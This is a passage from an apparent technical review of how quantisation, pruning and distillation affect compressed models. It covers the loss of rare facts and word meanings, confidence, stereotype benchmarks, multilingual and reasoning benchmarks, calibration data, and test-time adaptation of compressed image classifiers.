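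Their results for individual questions offer some indirect evidence. In 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, compressed models lost a larger share of previously correct answers in the head than in the tail. Removing 5% of Llama's layers, for example, eliminated 19.1% of previously correct answers in the tail and 38% to 40% in the other groups. Guesses that stay the same after compression could also produce this pattern, since a model that always answers "politician" will still be right about the same people.

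On Head-to-Tail, the head lost a larger share of its correct answers than the tail in only 48 of 105 combinations, about what chance would produce. Retention can still be higher in the tail because it counts new correct answers as well as lost ones. For example, a model might answer 600 of 1,000 head questions and 100 of 1,000 tail questions correctly before compression. If it then loses 45% of those correct answers in each group and gains 15 new ones in each, retention is 57.5% in the head and 70% in the tail. The evidence that compression damages knowledge of famous facts more is therefore weaker than it appears from the count of 104, though it still counts against the idea that obscure facts are always lost first.

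### Confidence in newly wrong answers

Wu and colleagues also measured how confident the models were when they lost a fact. To score confidence, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its answer, then used 20% of the questions to adjust the scores to match actual accuracy. The table gives results for Llama on the remaining PopQA questions.

| Compression | Correct answers lost | Median confidence, tail | Median confidence, head |
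|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 22.6% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 2-bit GPTQ | 97.3% | about 0.03 | about 0.03 |

With 4-bit GPTQ, a filter that rejected answers with confidence below 0.5 would still let through about half of the answers that compression made wrong in the tail, and more than half of those in the head. Confidence fell almost to zero only when the model had collapsed. Expected calibration error is not a useful warning sign either, because it fell in 100 of the 105 combinations on PopQA. This was partly because a collapsed model is always wrong and never confident, which counts as good calibration.

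It is less clear that compression makes models overconfident. The original model answered these questions correctly, so it was probably already confident about many of them. Comparing confidence on the same questions before and after compression would show whether the compressed model had become less certain, even if not by enough to reflect its errors.

### Changes that cancel out across groups

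Average scores on tests for social stereotypes can hide changes in a model's individual answers. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which measures whether a model prefers to link occupations with the stereotypical gender. After 3-bit quantisation with OmniQuant, this preference rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 points for sentences with female pronouns, so the overall score hardly changed.

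Changes for single occupations were much larger. When Wu and colleagues pruned Llama with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, its stereotypical preference for "secretary" fell by 53.1 points, while the overall score fell by 2.2. They chose this example as the largest of many, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 14.1 to 77.7 points. The example is good evidence that an average can hide large changes, but a poor estimate of their usual size.

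Whether pruning raises or lowers a model's score also depends on the test. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights and measured how often it correctly answered "not stated" to questions that invite a stereotype. Three standard pruning methods lowered the score on the BBQ benchmark from 76.4% to between 67% and 69%. On UnQover, a similar benchmark, magnitude pruning lowered it from 30.1% to 17.9%, but Wanda, another pruning method, raised it to 42.0%.

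*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a finding by Hua, Lotfi and Chen that, across 50 quantised models, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the average score stayed the same. The switches were most common on questions where the original model was least certain, as the margin argument predicts.

### Rare words and their meanings

Singh and colleagues tested knowledge that is harder to guess. They asked quantised language models for a one-sentence definition of each of 429 rare English words, such as "recondite" and "pusillanimous". In a separate test, they asked for three sentences containing each word. The models had between 0.35 and 14 billion parameters and were ready-made files of the kind people download to run on their own computers.

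The table compares the original models with versions stored at about 2.6 bits per weight.

| Model | Sentences containing the word | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% to 89% | 84% to 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% to 58% | 82% to 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% to 53% | 87% to 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% to 92% | 89% to 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% to 91% | 90% to 87% |

The full-precision Granite model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The quantised model replied that it was not a recognised English word, but still used it in a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

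At the lowest precision tested, every model below 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of its correct definitions. Most larger models lost less than 15%, although a 3.8-billion-parameter model lost 43% and three others stopped producing useful text. At a standard 4-bit setting, no model with at least 1 billion parameters had a significant loss.

The sentence test is much easier than the definition test, because the prompt supplies the word and the model only has to copy it. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that quantisation especially harms rare words. Singh and colleagues ran a better control with 100 common words. Quantisation harmed rare words more than common ones in all eight models below 2 billion parameters, and the difference was significant in six. The smallest model, at about 3 bits, lost 47.3% of its rare-word definitions but only 2.9% of its common-word ones,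 and the smaller loss could be chance. Among the rare words, the loss also grew with rarity in six of the seven small models available at the lowest precision.

The scoring seems sound enough for these comparisons. A language model judged every definition, and an automatic check against a list of synonyms was too strict, with a share marked correct about 10 points lower than the language model's. But the check was similarly strict with the original and quantised models, so the two methods' estimates of the relative loss were on average within 2.5 points of each other. A person who checked 65 definitions against dictionaries agreed with the language model on 62.

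Singh and colleagues argue that their results do not conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose models had at least 8 billion parameters, a size at which rare words also survived. Their argument is reasonable, but guessing may matter as much as size. A model can guess an obscure person's occupation by luck but is very unlikely to guess the meaning of "recondite", so definition scores can fall much further when the underlying knowledge is lost.

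### What counts as rare

Hooker and colleagues did not count how often images like their exemplars occur in training, so these images may be difficult without being rare. Khalid and colleagues counted training images, and their rarest class has 88. Wu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views, which measure public interest and only indirectly reflect how often a fact appears in a model's training text.

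The rare words are much less rare than the diseases in absolute terms. Their median frequency is 2.34 on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of the number of uses per billion words, or about one use in every 4.6 million words. A trillion words of ordinary text would contain such a word roughly 200,000 times. Small quantised versions of a model trained on that much text can still lose the word's meaning, so even something that appears many times in the training data can be vulnerable.

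The original model also tends to perform better on common inputs, which makes the effects of frequency and original accuracy hard to separate. Singh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues of factual recall in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In that study, quantisation had little effect where the original model was already reliable, and did more harm where its accuracy was lower, whether or not the fact was obscure. Comparing common and rare items that the original model handled with similar accuracy and confidence would help to show whether rarity adds any risk of its own.

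None of these studies tests the kind of rarity that the memorisation account describes. A future study could use the test images whose correct classification Feldman and Zhang found to depend strongly on one training image. If pruning erases memorised examples, it should reduce accuracy more on these images than on equally difficult ones that do not depend on any single training example.

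## Benchmark comparisons of compressed language models

Benchmark studies can rarely establish that a test is out-of-distribution, because language models learn from so much of the web and few developers publish a full list of their sources. A medical case, a sentence in Swahili or a maths problem may look unusual but closely resemble something in the training data. Researchers therefore use proxies for unfamiliar data, and a large drop in performance on any of these can have causes other than distribution shift.

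| Stand-in | What a large loss may show | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks unlike the calibration data | Compression damaged weights that the calibration text rarely used | The tasks may be harder or use different scoring |
| Less-represented languages | Compression harms what the model saw less often in training | The original model was less certain in these languages, so more answers were close calls |
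| Long inputs | The model copes worse with lengths that were rare in training | Longer inputs give the model more chances to make a mistake |
| Multi-step reasoning | Little about shift, since worked maths is common on the web | Errors accumulate from step to step |

### Losses on knowledge and reasoning

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering seven compression methods tested mainly on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Wanda and SparseGPT removed half the weights, either without a fixed pattern or in the 2:4 pattern. AWQ and GPTQ stored the weights in 4 bits, and SmoothQuant stored both weights and activations in 8 bits. The distilled models began as reduced copies of their teachers. Minitron halved Llama by removing layers (Depth) or narrowing them (Width), and Low-Rank Clone made Qwen 43% smaller.

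Von Rad and colleagues average the retention rates over the benchmarks in each group of tasks. The knowledge group has five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. The reasoning group has GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions. The last group has Global-MMLU-Lite (exam questions in many languages) and BBQ (social bias). Each cell below gives Llama's retention percentage, then Qwen's.

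| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and bias | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 83.7 / 90.4 | 68.2 / 92.9 | 40.2 / 79.2 | 73.0 / 84.4 |
| SparseGPT, 50% unstructured | 85.5 / 93.4 | 73.5 / 94.1 | 47.5 / 76.5 | 88.3 / 68.9 |
| Wanda, 50% in 2:4 pattern | 61.1 / 82.8 | 51.7 / 63.2 | 30.7 / 50.5 | 43.5 / 71.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% in 2:4 pattern | 67.7 / 85.2 | 59.4 / 64.3 | 29.9 / 46.8 | 51.8 / 73.3 |
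| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 99.8 / 99.0 | 96.5 / 99.7 | 87.4 / 95.4 | 100 / 100 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 99.9 / 99.1 | 90.1 / 96.1 | 81.2 / 99.1 | 89.4 / 91.1 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 / 99.5 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 87.6 / 97.5 | 96.5 / 95.6 |
| Minitron-Depth, 50% | 92.3 / – | 66.1 / – | 47.0 / – | 49.4 / – |
| Minitron-Width, 50% | 95.1 / – | 65.3 / – | 61.4 / – | 44.7 / – |
| Low-Rank Clone, 43% | – / 91.9 | – / 94.1 | – / 57.3 | – / 91.1 |

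Unstructured Wanda pruning kept 83.66% of Llama's knowledge performance but only 40.15% of its reasoning performance. Minitron-Depth kept 92.25% of knowledge and 46.96% of reasoning performance, while quantisation kept more than 97% of knowledge performance. Qwen generally lost less than Llama. Two models with 3 billion parameters also kept more of their knowledge performance than their reasoning performance.

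The gap between knowledge and reasoning is far too large to be due to chance. For Wanda on Llama, the 95% confidence intervals are 82.0% to 85.3% for knowledge and 32.1% to 48.2% for reasoning. The instruction scores are much less certain because IFBench has only 300 prompts. Wanda's score of 73.0%, for example, has an interval of 52.1% to 93.8%.

Quantisation did better than pruning even though it saved more space. The 4-bit Llama files were 5.4 GB, while the pruned files stayed at the original 15.0 GB because they still stored the pruned weights as zeros.

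One follow-up experiment is hard to reconcile with the main results. Von Rad and colleagues pruned only selected parts of Llama, such as the attention weights or the first half of the layers, for an overall sparsity of just 9.62%. Reasoning retention was 10% to 21%, far lower than at 50% sparsity. Light pruning shouldn't do more harm than heavy pruning, so something other than the number of weights removed, perhaps the answer format, may have affected these scores.

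Von Rad and colleagues also used three datasets that their source benchmark labels out-of-distribution. After unstructured Wanda pruning, Llama's score on product reviews rose from 92.2 to 93.8, but its score on synthetic medical cases fell from 79.5 to 46.2. SparseGPT at the same sparsity left the medical score at 79.5. The medical dataset has only 100 cases, and both datasets were public before Llama-3.1 came out, so this is weak evidence about distribution shift in general.

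*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen et al., 2026) compared three kinds of 4-bit quantisation with SparseGPT pruning at 50% sparsity, both unstructured and 2:4, on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results support the view that quantisation generally does less damage than pruning, with some exceptions. For example, AWQ, a quantisation method, cut the share of programming problems that DeepSeek-V2-Lite solved on its first attempt from 50.6% to 22.6%.

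They also conclude that broad knowledge is relatively stable, but their scores support this less clearly. The table compares retention on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and GSM8K, where a maths answer counts as correct if the right number can be recovered from the output.

| Model | C-Eval, 4-bit AWQ | GSM8K, 4-bit AWQ | C-Eval, 50% unstructured | GSM8K, 50% unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
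| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 95% | 84% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 96% | 72% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 97% | 84% | 103% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 93% | 76% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99% | 102% | 88% | 96% |
| Llama-70B | 99% | 100% | 86% | 95% |

In four of the six pruned models, maths held up better than exam knowledge, the reverse of what von Rad and colleagues found. The calibration data may explain the difference. Von Rad and colleagues used web text, whereas Ning and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on Alpaca, a collection of mostly English instructions and answers, which resembles GSM8K more than it resembles a Chinese exam.

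### Calibration data as a source of shift

SparseGPT chooses the pruned weights $\widetilde{W}$ of each layer to keep the layer's output on the calibration inputs $X$ as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \lVert WX - \widetilde{W}X \rVert_F^2$$

As with Wanda, nothing in the compression procedure preserves the layer's response to patterns missing from $X$, so a task familiar to the original model can still be out-of-distribution for the procedure.

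Von Rad and colleagues tested this by replacing the default calibration text with equal numbers of training examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model and calibration | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 76.8 | 30.2 | 61.4 | 79.1 |
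| Llama, SparseGPT 50%, default | 36.9 | 8.4 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Llama, SparseGPT 50%, reasoning | 55.0 | 12.0 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama, AWQ 4-bit, default | 73.3 | 22.0 | 61.2 | 79.2 |
| Llama, AWQ 4-bit, reasoning | 77.9 | 21.6 | 61.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen, original | 86.7 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT 50%, default | 74.9 | 43.2 | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT 50%, reasoning | 80.1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.1 |
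| Qwen, AWQ 4-bit, default | 86.6 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, AWQ 4-bit, reasoning | 84.5 | 73.8 | 68.0 | 54.7 |

The new calibration data recovered about 45% of the performance Llama had lost on GSM8K after pruning, without changing the sparsity. On MATH-500, it recovered almost half of what Qwen had lost. Some of the damage to reasoning at 50% sparsity therefore came from a poor match between the calibration text and the task.

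It is less clear whether the new data protected reasoning in general, because GSM8K and MATH supplied both calibration examples and test questions. On GPQA-Diamond, which supplied no calibration examples, Llama's score rose from 22.2% to 24.8% and Qwen's fell from 28.2% to 27.3%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so changes this small could easily be due to chance. Llama's gain of 8.6 points on MMLU is better evidence that the benefit can extend to other benchmarks, although MMLU resembles the science questions in the calibration set.

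Von Rad and colleagues conclude that quantisation is much less sensitive than pruning to the choice of calibration data. This conclusion holds for gains in reasoning, but the largest loss in the table comes from quantisation. Calibrating AWQ on reasoning problems lowered Qwen's HellaSwag score by 25 points compared with using the default calibration data. Bukhari and colleagues found that calibrating 4-bit robot policies on familiar tasks did no clear harm on altered ones, so the risk may come mainly from calibration sets as narrow as the reasoning set.

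Von Rad and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Williams and Aletras (2024) found that the choice of calibration data can affect performance on language-understanding tasks after pruning or quantisation, and Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that adjusting this data can improve multilingual performance.

Removing whole layers causes another kind of shift, inside the network. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, start from the fact that each layer of a transformer adds an update to the values it receives:

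$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Even on ordinary text, removing layer $\ell$ gives the next layer an input it never received in training, $h^{(\ell-1)}$ instead of $h^{(\ell)}$. To correct this, Bahri and colleagues run a few hundred calibration samples through the original model, fit a linear approximation of the removed layer's update, and insert it in the layer's place.

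One study removed 25% of the layers from four models, choosing the layers in six ways, and then corrected for the resulting shift. The correction raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks in 22 of the 24 cases, but the median gain was under 2 points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy had fallen from 71.0% to 43.3% and recovered to 59.1%. When the layers were chosen by their effect on perplexity, the same model's accuracy fell only to 61.2%, and the correction added 1 point. The choice of layers can therefore matter more than the correction.

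### Multiple choice, free answers and perplexity

As on PopQA, lucky guesses can inflate retention rates, and guessing alone scores about 25% on questions with four options. Subtracting the chance score $c$ from both scores gives a better estimate of what remains:

$$r = \frac{s^{\text{compressed}} - c}{s^{\text{original}} - c}$$

Llama scored 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond before Wanda pruning and 23.3% after it. The ordinary retention rate (the score after pruning divided by the score before) is therefore 70%, even though the pruned model did slightly worse than random guessing. Retention was only 25% on GSM8K and MATH-500, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

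Correcting all the tests for chance lowers Wanda's knowledge retention on Llama from 84% to about 72% and its reasoning retention from 40% to about 17%, counting GPQA-Diamond as zero. Guessing therefore doesn't explain why reasoning suffered more, because correcting for it widens the gap. The correction also strengthens the opposite result from Ning and colleagues. With chance subtracted from C-Eval, all six of their models retained more on GSM8K than on C-Eval at 50% unstructured sparsity.

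Results from an older benchmark, LLM-KICK, seem to contradict the finding that compression largely preserves factual knowledge. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) introduced the benchmark to test knowledge, the use of information supplied in the prompt, and instruction following. According to the summary in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), every pruning method substantially reduced performance on knowledge-intensive tasks at only 25% to 30% sparsity. After N:M pruning, models lost more than 97% of their accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options.

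Guessing explains much of the conflict between the MMLU and FreebaseQA results, because random answers score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. Pruning Llama with Wanda's 2:4 pattern lowered its MMLU score from 61.4% to 27.6%. The pruned model kept 45% of its original score but only 7% of its margin above chance, which is much closer to the collapse on FreebaseQA.

Compression may also preserve a model's ability to recognise an answer better than its ability to produce one. Minitron-Depth kept 99% of Llama's score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. But on 100 open-ended questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from Wikipedia, it scored 15, compared with 40 for Llama and 37 for the 4-bit GPTQ model. HotpotQA is also harder than MMLU, so a fairer test would ask the same questions with and without answer options.

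Free-form answers aren't always more revealing, because their scores can depend on format. Ning and colleagues scored GSM8K both flexibly and strictly, and strict scoring required a set answer format. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its score from 76.0% to 72.3% under flexible scoring but from 33.5% to 16.9% under strict scoring, so most of the strict loss came from a change in format. Pruning the same model to 50% unstructured sparsity raised its strict score to 43.7% but lowered its flexible score to 70.4%.

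On TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions, multiple-choice questions showed the damage from pruning more clearly than written answers did. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 40.4% to 28.5%, while its written answers scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers. Ning and colleagues rightly don't count the higher similarity score as an improvement in truthfulness, since a false answer can be worded much like a true one.

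LLM-KICK's other main finding was that perplexity can fail to reflect such losses. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in an answer are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 50 decides whether the answer is right, and compression lowers the model's probability of getting each such token right from 99% to 90%. Perplexity rises by only 0.2%, but the chance that an answer with ten such tokens is fully correct falls from 90% to 35%.

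Newer results show the same problem at 4 bits. GPTQ raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.5%, from 5.61 to 5.75, but cut its accuracy on MATH-500 by a third, from 30.2% to 19.8%. Heavier damage does show clearly in perplexity, which rose to 8.61 at 50% unstructured sparsity with Wanda.

### Languages other than English

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. Quantisation affected the languages differently and occasionally improved performance. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) examined a popular method that uses a sample text to decide which weights get more bits, and found that using an English sample did not disproportionately harm performance in other languages.

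Von Rad and colleagues disagree. They see an English bias in compression because, for example, GPTQ kept 99.9% of Llama's knowledge score but only 90.1% of its multilingual score. But half of the multilingual score comes from BBQ, which is in English. Global-MMLU-Lite allows a better comparison because it includes English questions in the same format. The table shows how many points Llama lost in English and, on average, in the 14 other languages.

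| Method | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% unstructured | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Minitron-Depth, 50% | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Minitron-Width, 50% | 5.5 | 14.0 |

Quantisation lowered scores at least as much in English as in other languages. The two Minitron models lost far more in other languages than in English, probably because the distillation text was mainly English, although von Rad and colleagues did not test this explanation. The gap was smaller with Wanda pruning, which on Qwen lowered scores by about 6 points both in English and in other languages. There are only 400 questions per language, so differences of a point or two mean little.

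Von Rad and colleagues also found no consistent extra harm to the languages they class as low-resource (Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba). However, raw scores hide some of the harm because they include correct guesses. In Yoruba, for example, the original Llama scored 35.3%, only about 10 points above chance. Wanda at 50% unstructured sparsity kept about 57% of Llama's above-chance score in the high-resource languages and 30% in the low-resource ones, while Minitron-Depth kept about 61% and 46%. The 4-bit models showed no such disadvantage, with GPTQ keeping 77% and 83%.

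### Long inputs and reasoning models

Input length makes a cleaner stand-in than language, because researchers can lengthen the input while keeping the task the same. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) takes this approach with RULER, a set of synthetic tasks of adjustable length. The analysis compares each quantised model with its 16-bit original and estimates whether the effect of quantisation changes as inputs grow beyond 8,000 tokens:

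$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{Q} + \beta_{L} + \beta_{QL} + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\beta_Q$ is the effect of quantisation, $\beta_L$ the effect of length, and $\beta_{QL}$ any extra loss when the two combine. The $u$ terms allow for differences between models and tasks.

Quantisation can lower accuracy by more points on long inputs without making a model more sensitive to length. Suppose it lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% on short inputs and from 80% to 74% on long ones. The loss in points triples, but the odds of a correct answer fall by about the same factor, so $\beta_{QL}$ is close to zero. More points are lost on the long task because it was harder to begin with, and more of its answers were near the boundary between right and wrong.

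Von Rad and colleagues tested compression on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. On GSM8K, two models with 8 billion parameters lost fairly little accuracy at 4 bits. Qwen3-8B fell from 88.0% to 86.7% with GPTQ and 85.4% with AWQ, and a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71.0% to 67.0% with GPTQ and 70.3% with AWQ. Pruning with Wanda to 50% unstructured sparsity lowered the two models to 63.0% and 46.0%, respectively. Smaller models sometimes lost much more at 4 bits. GPTQ lowered Qwen3-1.7B from 69.0% to 49.7%, and AWQ lowered Qwen3-0.6B from 41.3% to 30.1%.

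GSM8K is a fairly easy test for the 8-billion-parameter models, and harder problems might reveal larger losses in them too. Von Rad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that reports substantial losses in reasoning under several quantisation schemes. Some of the GSM8K results look unreliable. The original Qwen3-32B scored 71.7%, well below the 14-billion-parameter model's 89.3%. When pruned to the same sparsity with each method, it scored 0.8% with SparseGPT but 72.6% with Wanda. Problems with answer formats or the 8,192-token output limit could produce such scores.

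### Errors that accumulate over steps

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small quantisation errors may accumulate over long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot recover from a mistake, it solves a problem of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Lowering $p$ from 99% to 97% therefore reduces the share of 30-step problems it solves from 74% to 40%, even if every step is familiar to the model.

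We can use this model to roughly check the published scores. When errors are rare at each step, an accuracy of $a = p^n$ corresponds to about $-\ln a$ errors per problem. If compression raises the error rate of every step by the same proportion, $-\ln a$ should rise by about that proportion on both easy and hard problems.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Errors per GSM8K problem | Errors per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|
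| Original | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 0.31 (up 19%) | 1.43 (up 19%) |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 0.31 (up 18%) | 1.51 (up 26%) |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 0.33 (up 27%) | 1.62 (up 35%) |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 1.64 (up 520%) | 2.58 (up 115%) |

A fairly similar rise in errors per step on both tests would explain the quantised models' results well. GPTQ retains 93% of the original model's performance on GSM8K and 66% on MATH-500, but this gap need not mean that quantisation especially harms difficult maths. The explanation fits Wanda poorly, because its errors rose sixfold on the easier problems and only doubled on the harder ones. The calculation is crude because it treats all problems in a test as equally difficult, and the original model may have had no chance of solving many MATH-500 problems.

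Errors accumulating over many steps and unfamiliar problems can also jointly reduce accuracy. Calibrating SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead of web text lowered the errors per GSM8K problem from 1.00 to 0.60 at the same 50% sparsity. The problems were no shorter, so the better-matched calibration data must have made each step more reliable. Separating the two causes would require familiar and unfamiliar problems with the same number of steps.

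On IFEval, where a prompt can contain several checkable instructions, Ning and colleagues found that pruned models still followed many individual instructions but satisfied fewer whole prompts. They interpret this as a loss of the ability to coordinate constraints, but independent failures on individual instructions can explain the scores without such a loss. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B followed 52.5% of individual instructions, down from 82.4%. If the failures were independent, it should satisfy about 38% of whole prompts, with the number of instructions per prompt inferred from the original model's scores. It satisfied 39.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation predicts 47%, and the model satisfied 45.5%.

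Repeated attempts help distinguish occasional slips from lost ability. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B at 50% unstructured sparsity kept 70% of the original's success rate on a single sampled attempt, but 89% when one success in 100 attempts was enough. It could still solve most of the problems, but less reliably. With 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B kept 19% on one attempt and only 21% with 100, so for most problems it could no longer produce a correct program even in 100 attempts.

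## Experiments on adapting a compressed model to new data

A model that performs badly on new data can still be useful if it can adapt. It may adjust to unlabelled inputs while in use, learn a new task by fine-tuning on labelled examples, or learn a task from examples in its prompt. The effect of compression depends on the compression method and the kind of adaptation. Removing whole channels makes it much harder for image classifiers to learn from unlabelled images, but quantised classifiers still benefit from them. Many pruned models fine-tune well, and pruned language models lose the ability to recall facts before they lose the ability to use a prompt.

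Adaptability is how much a model improves when given new data, so measuring it requires the model's accuracy both before and after. Suppose examples in the prompt raise a dense model's accuracy from 40% to 70% and a pruned model's from 20% to 55%. The pruned model is less accurate both before and after, but it gains more from the examples (35 points versus 30).

### Learning from unlabelled images

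Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, without labels. Its best-known form, entropy minimisation, relies on the model's own confidence. The model first predicts probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ over the $C$ classes for a batch of new images, and the software computes the entropy of each prediction:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The software finds the gradient of the entropy with respect to a small set of parameters, usually the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. It adjusts these parameters slightly to lower the entropy, then repeats the process with the next batch.

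Entropy minimisation makes a model more confident in its existing predictions, which helps if most of them are right. If too many are wrong, it reinforces the mistakes and can ruin even an uncompressed model. In *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied it to a full-precision vision transformer that scored 55.5% on the most severely corrupted images in ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose to 59.6% when they reset the parameters after each corruption. Without resets, it had fallen to 0.1% by the tenth pass through the corruptions.

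### Adaptation after structured compression

*On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* (Corti, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well networks adapt after whole channels or hidden units are removed. It compares five compression methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, and a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-Base) on ImageNet-C, with all 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

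| Method | What it does | Uses data |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Removes the units with the smallest weights | No |
| Folding | Groups similar units and replaces each group with its average | No |
| Wanda | Removes units with small weights and activations | Yes |
| Taylor | Removes units that matter least to the loss, judged by its slope | Yes |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Removes units that matter least to the loss, judged by its curvature | Yes |

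The ResNets reached sparsities of up to 95%. ViT-Base lost units only from its feed-forward layers, so its sparsity stopped at 46%.

Corti and colleagues adapted the ResNets with SAR, a form of entropy minimisation that skips unreliable predictions and favours flat minima. They adapted ViT-Base with SPA, which trains a model to give the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. For each method, they also ran a supervised version that adjusted the same parameters, with the same learning rate and number of steps, but used the correct labels. This version serves as an upper bound because it uses labels that are not available in ordinary use.

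At low sparsity, adaptation without labels was competitive with supervised adaptation, but the gap between them widened as compression increased, especially on ImageNet-C. It still widened after the researchers subtracted the gap already present in dense networks, and this held across most corruptions and in networks trained from three different seeds. FOA and PEA, two adaptation methods that need no gradients, also lost most of their benefit at high compression.

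Damage inside the networks appeared earlier. Corti and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment, which is close to 1 when two networks represent a set of images similarly and close to 0 when their representations are unrelated. They compared each compressed network with its dense original and recorded the layer with the lowest score. In the ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, unlabelled adaptation left representations degraded at only 2% sparsity, whereas supervised adaptation consistently brought them closer to the original's.

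A pruned network can represent images differently from the original and still classify them correctly, so that result does not mean that removing 2% of a network makes adaptation fail in practice. The similarity score before adaptation predicted accuracy afterwards only weakly in the ResNet-18s, but strongly in ViT-Base.

Structured pruning also limits how varied a layer's activations can be. If a layer is cut from 512 channels to 256, its activations can vary in at most 256 independent directions, and adjusting normalisation parameters cannot add more. But the supervised version has the same limit, so the limit alone can't explain why that version does better.

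### How the unlabelled signal fails

The gradient of the entropy explains much of the gap. For adjustable parameters $\phi$, it is

$$\nabla_\phi H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log(C p_c)\,\nabla_\phi p_c$$

When every class has probability $1/C$, each logarithm is zero and the gradient vanishes, so a network whose predictions have become uniform after compression gets no training signal. By contrast, the supervised gradient for an image with correct class $y$ is $-\nabla_\phi p_y / p_y$, and the factor $1/p_y$ grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class.

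The entropy gradient can also be large but point the wrong way. The invented example below gives the gradients with respect to the scores of three classes. Cosine similarity ranges from 1, when the two gradients point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions.

| Predicted probabilities | Correct class | Size of entropy gradient | Size of supervised gradient | Cosine similarity |
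|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | First | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Second | 0.29 | 0.93 | −0.71 |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | First | 0.008 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the network is fairly confident but wrong, so lowering the entropy increases the error. In the third row, the entropy gradient points in the right direction but is about 100 times smaller than the supervised gradient.

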